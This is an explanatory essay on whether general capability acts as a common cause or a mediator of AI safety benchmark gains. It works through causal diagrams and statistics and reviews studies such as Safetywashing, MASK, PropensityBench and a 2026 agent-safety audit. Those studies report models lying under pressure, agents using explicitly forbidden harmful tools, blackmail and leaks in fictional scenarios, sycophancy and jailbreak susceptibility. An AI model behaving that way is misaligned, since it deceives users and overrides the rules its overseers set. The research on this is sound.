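# Capability as common cause or mediator of AI safety improvements, and what follows for research priorities

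## What does it mean for capability to be a common cause or a mediator?

AI safety research tries to make AI models less likely to cause harm, while capability research tries to make them able to do more. The two are hard to separate because models that can do more also tend to score better on safety tests. This pattern has several possible explanations. The resources behind a bigger model may improve each safety trait separately. Those resources may instead make the model more competent, which may in turn improve the traits. Or work on one trait may make the model more competent and so improve another trait. The correct explanation determines what a safety team can expect from its work and which work is worth funding.

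Suppose a laboratory trains a larger version of its language model. The new model is better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence more closely matches how often it is right. For example, answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct closer to 70% of the time. It is also less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse forbidden requests. The laboratory publishes both improvements in a report.

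Real reports have roughly this shape. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, has a chapter on jailbreaks and another on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 lists gains in coding and mathematics. It also reports that the model resists prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) at least as well as its predecessor. However, the model's rate of harmless answers to single requests fell slightly.

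In the imaginary laboratory's report, the model's size could have made it both better calibrated and harder to trick. Nothing in the report supports the conclusion that the first improvement helped cause the second.

### The terms

Safety properties are measurable traits that bear on whether a model causes harm, such as calibration, honesty and resistance to jailbreaks. General capability is what a model can do across many tasks, and researchers usually estimate it from scores on a set of benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge and reasoning. Scale means the resources that go into a model: its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), its training data, and the computation used to train it (compute).

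Scale and capability are easy to confuse because increasing scale usually increases capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes two stages of training that help to distinguish them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how well it does so. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. That stage also uses compute, so o3 is not an example of capability without scale, but it does show that pretraining alone does not determine how capable a model is. Kaplan notes that reinforcement learning teaches models to be honest and harmless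 as well as to solve science problems and write code, so the same stage of training can improve both capability and safety properties.

Two measures correlate when models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. Synergy is stronger because it requires that progress on one safety property helps another. Synergy also has stricter definitions, and people can reasonably disagree about whether progress that helps by improving capability meets them.

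Two things often correlate without either causing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule that if two events correlate, either one causes the other or a third factor causes both. In Reichenbach's own example, a theatre troupe's leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on others. Both are then ill on 7.3% of nights. If each fell ill just as often but independently, both would be ill on only 2.9%. Yet curing the leading lady would not help the leading man. If we already know the food was bad, his chance of being ill is 80% whether or not she is ill.

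### Four causal diagrams

Below, A stands for calibration, B stands for resistance to jailbreaks, and each arrow means "improves". The examples are made up to show the structure and are not evidence that models work this way.

*scale → A, and scale → B*

More training text contains more forecasts together with their outcomes, from which a model may learn how confident to be. It also contains more accounts of con artists and their methods, from which the model may learn to recognize tricks. Scale is then a common cause of better calibration and better trick recognition, which rise together although neither affects the other. Capability also rises with scale, since more text teaches the model more chemistry, for example, but it contributes to neither of these improvements.

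*scale → capability, then capability → A and capability → B*

Now the larger model reasons better, which lets it estimate how likely its own answer is to be wrong and recognise that a request for a bedtime story about picking a particular lock is a request for instructions. OpenAI (2025) described such an arrow from capability to safety in the system card for its models o3 and o4-mini, writing that reasoning offers "new avenues for improving the safety and robustness of our models" because a model can reason about safety policies when it receives a risky prompt. A model that can reason about a policy still needs training to do so, and OpenAI has a method for this called deliberative alignment. Without such training, the arrow from capability to B might be weak or missing.

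More capability can also make a system less safe. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of how closely safety scores follow capability, observes that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands. If B were a system's lack of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capability would reduce B.

*work on A → capability → B*

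Suppose a team trains a model to check its reasoning before it states a confidence. The model's calibration improves, but the checking also catches slips in algebra and chemistry. The model therefore gets better at most things, and this greater capability helps it recognise more tricks. The improvement in recognising tricks is a capability-mediated gain, meaning an improvement in one safety property that arises because work on another made the model more capable.

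Training on human preferences is a familiar candidate for the first link of this chain. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they like. Ren and colleagues point out that humans prefer intelligent assistants, so a system that fits their preferences better may also be far more capable. For the chain to hold, the added capability must also improve some other safety property, which is a separate question.

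The first link can work in two ways. The training may raise both A and capability directly, or it may improve A, which then makes the model more capable. The difference doesn't matter for B, because the team's work raises capability either way.

*A → B*

Suppose instead that the team trains the model to notice when a question is unlike anything it has learned about. Its scores on knowledge and reasoning stay the same, because it knows no more than before. But many jailbreaks are oddly written, and a model that has learned to be cautious with odd questions may also be cautious with odd requests. If so, B improves with no change in capability. "Directly" means only that the path does not go through capability, however many steps it has.

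Several of these diagrams can hold at once, and probably do in most real models. If the arrow between the properties runs from B to A instead, the same reasoning applies with the letters swapped.

Two scores can also rise together because their tests overlap, even if there is no causal link between the properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a dartboard on which one target region lies inside another. Hits on the two regions correlate because any dart that hits the inner region also hits the outer one. Tests of calibration and capability can overlap in a similar way. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, takes the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Ren and colleagues show that it mixes calibration with accuracy, so a more accurate model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated.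 Before claiming that capability affects a safety property, researchers therefore have to check that the safety test does not partly measure capability.

### What happens to B if a team improves A

Suppose a laboratory's last three models scored 40, 50 and 60 on calibration and 30, 35 and 40 on resistance to jailbreaks, so every 10 points of calibration came with 5 points of resistance. A team then raises the middle model's calibration from 50 to 60 and changes nothing else. Should the laboratory expect that model's resistance to rise from 35 to 40?

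It depends on which diagram produced the pattern. Suppose for simplicity that a single diagram accounts for all of it.

| What produced the pattern | Resistance after the team's work | Resistance if the team also keeps capability at its old level |
|---|---|---|
| Scale improves calibration and resistance separately | 35 | 35 |
| Scale improves capability, which improves both | 35 | 35 |
| Work on calibration raises capability, which raises resistance | 40 | 35 |
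| Calibration improves resistance directly | 40 | 40 |

In the top two rows, a team improves calibration without changing scale or capability, which is easy to do. If a model is right only 75% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the team can add a step that turns every reported 90% into 75%. The model is now better calibrated at that level. Although the past pattern was real, nobody would expect this correction to stop a jailbreak, just as curing one actor would not cure the others.

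The phrase "changes nothing else" is ambiguous, which is the reason for the last column. It can mean that the team works only on calibration and lets any consequences follow, including a rise in capability. Causal inference calls the resulting change the total effect. The phrase can also mean that the team holds capability fixed, perhaps by comparing two equally capable models, only one of which had calibration training. That comparison measures the controlled direct effect. The two effects differ only where work on calibration raises capability and capability raises resistance. In that case, calibration work helps with jailbreaks if we measure the total effect, but not if we measure the controlled direct effect.

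If scale drives both calibration and resistance, progress on one is no reason to expect progress on the other, and a team that wants both must work on both or wait for a bigger model. If calibration directly improves resistance, a laboratory that works on calibration gets some resistance without separate work. The same is true if calibration improves resistance by raising capability, but then the laboratory also gets a more capable model and whatever else that makes possible, including misuse.

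### Two senses of "mediator"

In statistics, a mediator is a factor through which one thing affects another. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for health researchers, give the example of diet, which may be one way a person's social and economic position affects their risk of heart disease. They separate mediators from moderators, which change how strongly one thing affects another. (OpenAI's policy training would be a moderator if it determines how much a given rise in capability improves safety.) They also stress that whether a factor is a mediator depends on the causal question. Social support is a mediator when a community programme increases it and loneliness falls as a result, but it is a moderator when it weakens the link between depressive symptoms and suicidality.

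The claim that capability mediates a safety gain can mean two things. It can mean that scale improves a safety property by making the model more capable, as when a larger model is harder to trick because it is more capable. It can also mean that work on one safety property improves another by making the model more capable, as when a team improves calibration, which makes the model more capable and therefore harder to trick. Only the second meaning concerns synergy between safety properties. Even if capability fully mediated scale's effect on every safety property measured so far, it would still be possible that no safety property has ever helped another.

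If scale works through capability, then capability is both a mediator between scale and calibration and a common cause of calibration and resistance to jailbreaks. Its role therefore depends on which two things it is supposed to connect. For calibration and resistance, the order of events helps distinguish the roles. Schuler and colleagues, discussing confounders in medical research, explain that a common cause comes before the first factor and causes it, whereas a mediator comes after the first factor and results from it. Capability is thus a common cause if the model became capable and therefore calibrated, but a mediator if the calibration work came first and made the model capable. Scores alone will not show which happened because, as *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) puts it, mediation and confounding are "identical statistically".

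### Differential safety progress and safetywashing

Differential safety progress is improvement in safety beyond what comes with general capability. Safetywashing is presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

If the laboratory's larger model is better calibrated and harder to trick only because it is more capable, neither improvement is differential progress. A press release that presented them as results of safety research would be safetywashing, even if all its numbers were correct. If training improves calibration without changing capability, and better calibration makes the model harder to trick, both improvements are differential progress.

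The capability-mediated gain is awkward because the team set out to improve safety and did so. Its calibration gain may well exceed what the added capability alone would have produced, and to that extent it is differential. The gain in resistance is not differential, because any other method that raised capability by the same amount, in the respects that help a model recognise a trick, would have raised resistance just as much, even if its developers had no interest in safety.

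## How closely do safety scores follow general capability?

Each of the four diagrams could explain why two safety scores rise together as models become more capable. But many safety scores do not rise with capability, and some fall. Whether scores rise with capability depends on the safety test and, to a surprising degree, on which models the researchers compare.

Ren and colleagues made the broadest comparison of safety scores with general capability in *Safetywashing*. The models they tested are now old, but anyone can repeat the method on newer ones, and several of the results have held up.

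### The method

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models (language models trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions) on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. The models were all freely downloadable and ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters.

The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A score of 60% may be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another, so the researchers rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A rescaled score of +1 is one standard deviation above the benchmark's average.

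They then reduced each model's 12 numbers to one, using principal component analysis. This technique finds the weights, one per benchmark, that make the models' weighted totals differ from each other as much as possible. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win.) The weighted total is the model's capability score:

capability score = w₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on benchmark 12)

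Llama-3 70B Instruct came out at 4.58, and the smallest Qwen model at −7.56.

A single score fairly summarizes 12 benchmarks only if they mostly move together, and these did. The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. If the benchmarks had been unrelated, no weighted total would have accounted for much more than a twelfth, or 8%, in a large sample of models. For 27 base models, which have had pretraining but no chat training, the capability score accounted for even more of the variation, 78.3%.

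In the last step, Ren and colleagues reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer, then calculated the Spearman correlation between each safety score and the capability score. This correlation depends only on how the models rank. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The gaps between the ranks are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. The correlation can range from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical orders. Ren and colleagues write it as a percentage, so 0.8 becomes 80%, and call it the capabilities correlation.

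The correlation depends only on how the models rank, so it can be sizeable even when their scores barely differ. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that tests for power-seeking and harmful behaviour, the correlation was −49.9%, but scores varied little between models.

Ren and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each safety score and training compute, for the 21 chat models whose compute they could find or estimate. They estimated compute as 6 operations per parameter per token of training text (a token is a word or part of one), so a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. This check doesn't depend on the choice of capability benchmarks. A safety score's correlation with compute was usually close to its correlation with capability, because capability and compute are themselves closely correlated (96.5% among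 base models). For the same reason, comparing a safety score's two correlations cannot show whether scale or capability is responsible for a safety gain.

### What Ren and colleagues found

The table gives some of the results for chat models. A positive figure means that more capable models did better on safety.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
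|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| RMS calibration error | States confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1%* | not reported |
| GCG jailbreaks | Resists computer-generated attack text | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
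| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

*With accuracy on one benchmark, MMLU, instead of the capability score.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. MMLU, a test of knowledge across academic subjects, is one of the 12 benchmarks used to compute the capability score, and it correlates with that score at 83.2%. ETHICS, a test of moral understanding, is not one of the 12 but correlates at 82.2%, so it ranked these models by general capability about as well as MMLU did.

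Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low, even a strongly negative one. They are mainly worried about safetywashing, and for that purpose a strongly negative correlation is no worse than a low one. But the difference matters when asking whether safety follows capability. In this set of models, resistance to GCG jailbreaks was only weakly correlated with capability, whereas more capable models had a strong tendency to be more sycophantic.

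The negative figure for WMDP is unsurprising, since the test consists of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and models that answer more of them correctly get lower safety scores.

The other figures are harder to guess from a test's name or subject. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks its questions in two versions. The ambiguous version doesn't give enough information to answer, so a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. Scores on this version had a −37.3% correlation with capability. The other version supplies the missing information, so a model only needs to read carefully, and the correlation was 76.8%. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the second version as evidence of safety.

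About half of the safety benchmarks in the study followed capability closely. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of what a model knows about ethics are likely to follow capability, while tests of its propensities (what it tends to do) may not. They also warn against trusting that distinction without measuring the correlation.

### Scores that contain capability

Some safety scores follow capability because they partly measure it. The Brier score, for example, is the sum of a term that measures calibration and a separate term that does not.

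Take all the answers to which a model gives the same confidence c, and let a be the share of them that are right. The squared gap between confidence and outcome is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. The average gap is therefore a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c², which rearranges to

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The Brier score is the average of this quantity over all the model's answers, and lower is better. The first term is the calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. The second, the refinement term, does not contain c, so improving how the model states its confidence cannot change it. It shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%.

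Consider three predictors that answer yes/no questions:

| Stated confidence | Share right | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Always 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Always 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The top two predictors are both perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one has a much better Brier score. The predictor in the bottom row is overconfident, yet its Brier score is still better than that of the perfectly calibrated predictor at the top.

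Ren and colleagues found the same effect in real models. On MMLU, the correlation between accuracy and calibration was 95.5% with the Brier score but 20.1% with the RMS (root-mean-square) calibration error, which is the square root of the averaged first term. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, because accuracy stays about the same.

The 20.1% is not very stable either. It was 47.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. On MMLU it fell to −8.2% after temperature tuning, which raises or lowers a model's confidence across the board. So calibration seems to have at most a moderate link with accuracy, and a simple adjustment can remove much of it.

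TruthfulQA has a similar problem when models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. "I have no comment" is truthful but useless, so researchers can also multiply truthfulness by informativeness. Among chat models, capability had a correlation of 32.8% with truthfulness alone and 72.9% with the combined score. In robotics, *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) found that larger open models produce safe plans more often mainly because more of their plans work at all.

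The way a test is scored can also lower its correlation with capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One of the tests, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues could compare on three of the tests, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1, and the second-lowest score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Incompetence may have raised its AgentHarm score but can't fully explain it, because Mistral-Nemo, which had the lowest GPQA score, got only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

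R-Judge, another test in the audit, shows how much the scoring formula can matter even when the models' answers stay the same. Each model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated the share of safe records that each model labelled correctly, which had a correlation of only +0.16 with MMLU. Averaging that share with the equivalent share for unsafe records raised the correlation to +0.71. R-Judge's official score, F1, has a worse flaw, because a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models.

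### Knowing the right answer and acting on it

Developers often treat TruthfulQA as a test of honesty, although it mostly measures whether a model has its facts right. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated the two. (Richard Ren is the first author of both this study and *Safetywashing*.)

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers give the model a realistic task that pressures it to misstate the fact. They also ask about the fact neutrally several times, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. A model is accurate if its belief matches the truth. It lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and its honesty score is the share of examples in which it does not lie.

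Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Larger models knew more and lied more.

However, part of the second figure comes from the scoring. A model without a consistent belief can't lie under this definition, so small models score better on honesty partly because they know less. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, lied in 15.4% of cases and was honest in 15.9%. In the rest, it was evasive or had no clear belief. The version with 72 billion parameters did both more often, lying in 49.2% of cases and being honest in 23.2%. Among only the cases in which a model clearly lied or was clearly honest, lies made up 49% for the small model and 68% for the large one, so the large model still does worse, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

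Ren, Agarwal and colleagues tried their own correction, leaving out the examples on which a model had no belief. This weakened the negative correlation. The correlation disappeared when they also used a stricter score, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. The safest reading is that larger models did not become more honest. The evidence that they became less honest is weaker.

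Models with about the same knowledge also differed widely in how often they lied. Grok 2, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B were all accurate about 72% of the time, but they lied at rates of 63.0%, 53.5% and 28.0%, respectively. Something other than knowledge must account for most of that difference, and the developers' training choices are the obvious candidate.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour in agents. It put 12 models through 5,874 scenarios, each with a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and the other harmful and explicitly forbidden. The safe tool always returned an error. The researchers then sent up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, such as deadline warnings, and recorded whether the agent switched to the harmful tool. The harmful tool needed no input, so even a weak model could use it without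 technical difficulty.

When the researchers asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered correctly in over 99% of cases, so a test of whether they knew the rules would have found almost no difference between them. Under pressure, however, OpenAI's o3 used the tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 79.0%. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the instructions still described the consequences of using it.

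Sehwag and colleagues measured capability by LMArena rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The correlation between this rating and safety was about 0.10, though their text and graph caption disagree about whether more capable models were slightly safer or slightly less safe. With only twelve models, the usual 95% interval around 0.10 runs from about −0.5 to +0.6, so the result shows little more than that capability does not determine safety. Larger models from the same developer were not consistently safer: o3 was safer than o3-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was less safe than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

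### The 2026 audit

Wang and colleagues compared capability with three kinds of behaviour, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by combining scores on MMLU and GPQA, which they ran themselves in the same way for every model. The first behaviour was success at multi-step retail tasks, which is not a safety measure. The second was not blackmailing anyone or leaking confidential information in fictional scenarios that tempt an agent to do so. The third was refusing forbidden requests under three published jailbreaks.

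They later repeated the two safety comparisons with about 20 more models. They also calculated the correlation separately for each of six developers with at least four models and averaged the results.

| Behaviour | Original models | With newer models added | Average within developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | not tested | not tested |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) | −0.14 |
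| Refusing jailbreak requests | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) | +0.26 |

In the original set, capability correlated clearly with completing tasks but not with avoiding blackmail and leaks. This difference held when Wang and colleagues removed any single model or developer. It is consistent with MASK and PropensityBench, where more capable models perform better at what they attempt but do not behave better.

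The −0.44 on its own, which might be read as evidence that capability makes agents more treacherous, is much less secure. The correlation among the 19 newly added models was +0.07, which would be read as evidence that capability makes no difference. The audit also did not establish that the relationship has changed, because the uncertainty range for the difference between −0.44 and −0.16 includes zero.

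The averages within developers also hide wide variation. The more capable models were clearly safer at some developers and clearly less safe at others, so the figures partly cancelled out. Among the more capable models in the whole set, the share of decisions without blackmail or leaks ranged from 1% to 100%.

Safety scores on AgentHarm and the jailbreak test were still correlated after Wang and colleagues statistically removed measured capability from both (partial correlation +0.72). But both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so they come close to measuring the same property.

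The audit measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning about set questions, not skill with tools. Some of what it treats as unrelated to capability may therefore reflect a kind of capability it did not measure. The researchers also ran each model only once on each test.

### How much depends on the choice of models

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between recognising safe records in R-Judge and scoring well on AgentHarm. Early in their work, with seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which they took for a trade-off. When they later drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Any claim about safety and capability that rests on seven or eight models therefore deserves suspicion.

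The kind of training the models have had matters too. Ren and colleagues ran most of their tests on both base models and chat models:

| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 70.3% | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| Plain harmful requests | −65.5% | −18.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −79.2% | −31.4% |
| GCG jailbreaks | −61.5% | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | −65.6% | −66.8% |
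| WMDP biosecurity | −92.5% | −87.5% |

The correlations for harmful requests and jailbreaks are far more negative among base models than among chat models. This is probably because base models haven't been trained to refuse, so a more capable one gives a more competent answer to a harmful request. Chat training often includes refusals, and the quality of that training can matter more than the model's capability. Someone who studied only base models would have concluded that capability makes models much less resistant to jailbreaks.

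Sycophancy looks stable in this table, but it has varied since. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares Google's larger Pro models with its smaller Flash models on a scale where higher means more sycophantic. Pro was worse in the 2.5 generation, at 1.94 against 1.71, but slightly better in the 3.0 generation, at 1.46 against 1.53. Both models improved between generations, and Pro's drop of 0.48 was about twice the largest gap between Pro and Flash.

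*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models apply human rights to the circumstances of people's lives, and it includes some of the newest models in these comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark's own capability measure but 0.09 points lower on safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on safety. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score of all 15 models, but its safety score was barely above that of Kimi K2.6, which scored more than a point lower on capability.

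Some recent results also link greater capability to greater safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, and it found that models that followed instructions better were generally safer. The benchmark excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so the result doesn't depend on whether failures count as safe or unsafe. But the trend was clearest among proprietary models, and safety training may explain some of it.

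None of these newer studies directly replicates *Safetywashing*, since they use different safety tests and different measures of capability. Their disagreements could therefore come from the tests as well as the models.

### Which measures follow capability

Scores on tests of knowledge follow capability closely, and the relationship barely depends on which models are tested. The correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA were around 70% or higher in both base and chat models, and the correlation for accuracy in MASK was similar in newer models. Hazardous knowledge follows capability at least as closely, but it makes more capable models more dangerous unless their developers remove the knowledge or restrict access to it.

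How closely resistance to attack follows capability depends on the type of attack. Older tests, which add typos or misleading wording to ordinary questions, mostly measure whether a model can still answer the question. Ren and colleagues found that scores on one of these tests, AdvGLUE, had a 65.5% correlation with general capability, compared with 61.7% for the same kinds of question without the tampering. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), which sorts published results by whether each risk gets better or worse with scale, shows that the evidence on jailbreaks is mixed. In one study, people found larger models harder to trick when the models had been trained on human preferences. In another, many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a prompt with examples of bad behaviour, worked sooner on larger models. A third found no link between size and resistance within model families.

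Propensities do not all change in the same direction, and even one propensity can change direction from one generation of models to the next. Canale also compared propensities by measuring how much computation it takes to train a fault down to a fixed level in Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. For false answers, the computation needed hardly changed with model size. For expressed risky attitudes, it grew roughly as the square root of size, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. For sycophancy, the estimates were too uncertain to say whether the computation grew more slowly than model size.

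A correlation between capability and scores on a knowledge test will therefore probably hold for the next set of models, but a correlation with a propensity or with jailbreak resistance mostly reflects which models were studied and how their developers trained them.

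## Why can the same data fit both explanations?

A correlation can hold across generations of models without showing what causes it. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood explain why in *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect*. To measure either mediation or confounding by a common cause, researchers calculate how strongly one variable predicts another, then add a third variable to the analysis and see how much the relationship changes. Because the calculation is the same for both, researchers need outside knowledge of what causes what to tell whether the change is mediation or confounding.

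### One set of correlations, two diagrams

In a hypothetical example, capability correlates at 0.8 with calibration and at 0.7 with resistance to jailbreaks across many models. To keep the arithmetic simple, we measure everything in standard deviations and assume linear relationships, so each extra unit of a cause adds the same amount to its effect.

If capability is a common cause, a model that is one standard deviation more capable than average is typically 0.8 standard deviations better in calibration and 0.7 better in resistance. If nothing else connects the two properties, their correlation is the product, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

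If capability is instead a mediator, one extra standard deviation of calibration adds 0.8 standard deviations of capability, which adds 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 standard deviations of resistance. The correlation between calibration and resistance is again 0.56.

The partial correlation, which is what remains after removing capability from both scores, doesn't separate the diagrams either. Writing r for a correlation, A for calibration, B for resistance and C for capability, the formula is

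partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √[(1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)]

The top line is 0.56 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero in both cases.

| | Capability is a common cause | Capability is a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of calibration with capability | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of resistance with capability | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of calibration with resistance | 0.56 | 0.56 |
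| Partial correlation, with capability removed | 0 | 0 |
| Gain in resistance if a team raises calibration by 1 | 0 | 0.56 |

The diagrams differ only in the last row, which describes what would happen under an intervention. Testing a thousand times as many models would make the correlations more precise but would not show which diagram is correct. A chain running in the opposite direction, from resistance through capability to calibration, would fit the data just as well.

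The correlations can still rule out the possibility that either diagram is complete. If researchers could measure everything perfectly and the partial correlation were well above zero, calibration and resistance would have to be connected in some way that neither diagram shows.

### When to adjust for capability

Researchers often "adjust for" capability by including it in a regression, which in effect compares equally capable models. In the example, calibration predicts resistance with a slope of 0.56 before the adjustment and 0 after.

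If capability is a common cause, adjusting for it is right, and the adjusted slope of 0 is the true effect. In that case, well-calibrated models were harder to trick only because they were more capable, and better calibration would not have helped.

If capability is a mediator, the same adjustment removes the effect the researcher wanted to find. Comparing only equally capable models leaves out the improvement that calibration work brings by making models more capable. Economists face this problem when they study how education affects wages. Education raises wages partly by leading to better jobs, so comparing only people with the same type of job hides that part of the benefit. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) discusses such "bad controls", variables that move an estimate away from the intended effect when an analyst controls for them.

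Even if a correlation between two safety scores disappears after adjustment for capability, work on one property might still improve the other a lot by increasing capability. In the mediator case, the adjusted slope is correct, but it measures only whether calibration helps when capability stays the same.

### What a noisy capability score does

So far the example has assumed a perfect measure of capability. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how an imperfect measure can mislead. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature correctly reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt left it at 0.33. An analyst with only the ratings might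 conclude that ice cream sales help to predict swimming pool deaths even after accounting for heat.

The ratings had a reliability of 0.4. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from the thing it is supposed to measure, with the rest being noise. Noise shrinks a measure's correlations by the square root of its reliability. If the capability score in the calibration example has a reliability of 0.8, its correlation with calibration falls from 0.8 to about 0.72 and its correlation with resistance from 0.7 to about 0.63. The correlation between calibration and resistance is still 0.56, so the partial correlation is

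(0.56 − 0.448) / √(0.488 × 0.608) ≈ 0.21

Neither diagram has a direct link between calibration and resistance, yet both now give a partial correlation of 0.21. The leftover depends on how noisy the capability score is:

| Reliability of the capability score | Partial correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 |

More data makes this mistake more likely. With 20 models, a researcher couldn't tell a correlation of 0.21 from zero. With 500, the correlation would be clearly different from zero, and the researcher might take it for evidence of a direct link. Westfall and Yarkoni reported that false findings were most common when reliability was moderate and less common when it was very low. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* used a derivation that does not force both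 measures to be equally reliable, and found that this pattern was an artefact. In the calibration example, where only the capability score is noisy, a more reliable score always leaves a smaller false correlation.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, estimated that one general factor accounted for about 94% of the variation in models' overall scores. If the reliability of capability scores were 0.94, the leftover in the example would be only 0.07.

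That is probably too optimistic, because a score can be very consistent without measuring the kind of capability that matters for safety. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor, but two of its benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, remained correlated after controlling for that factor, probably because both depend on knowledge. Two safety tests could share a narrow skill in the same way. If that skill is a kind of capability, adjusting for a general score will only partly remove its effect.

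Noise in capability scores is not a good explanation for every leftover correlation. Wang and colleagues found a partial correlation of +0.72 between two tests of whether models go along with harmful requests. Capability correlated at only about +0.08 with one of them, so unless the capability scores were extremely noisy, the kind of capability they measure could have produced only a small correlation between the two tests.

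### Total, direct and indirect effects

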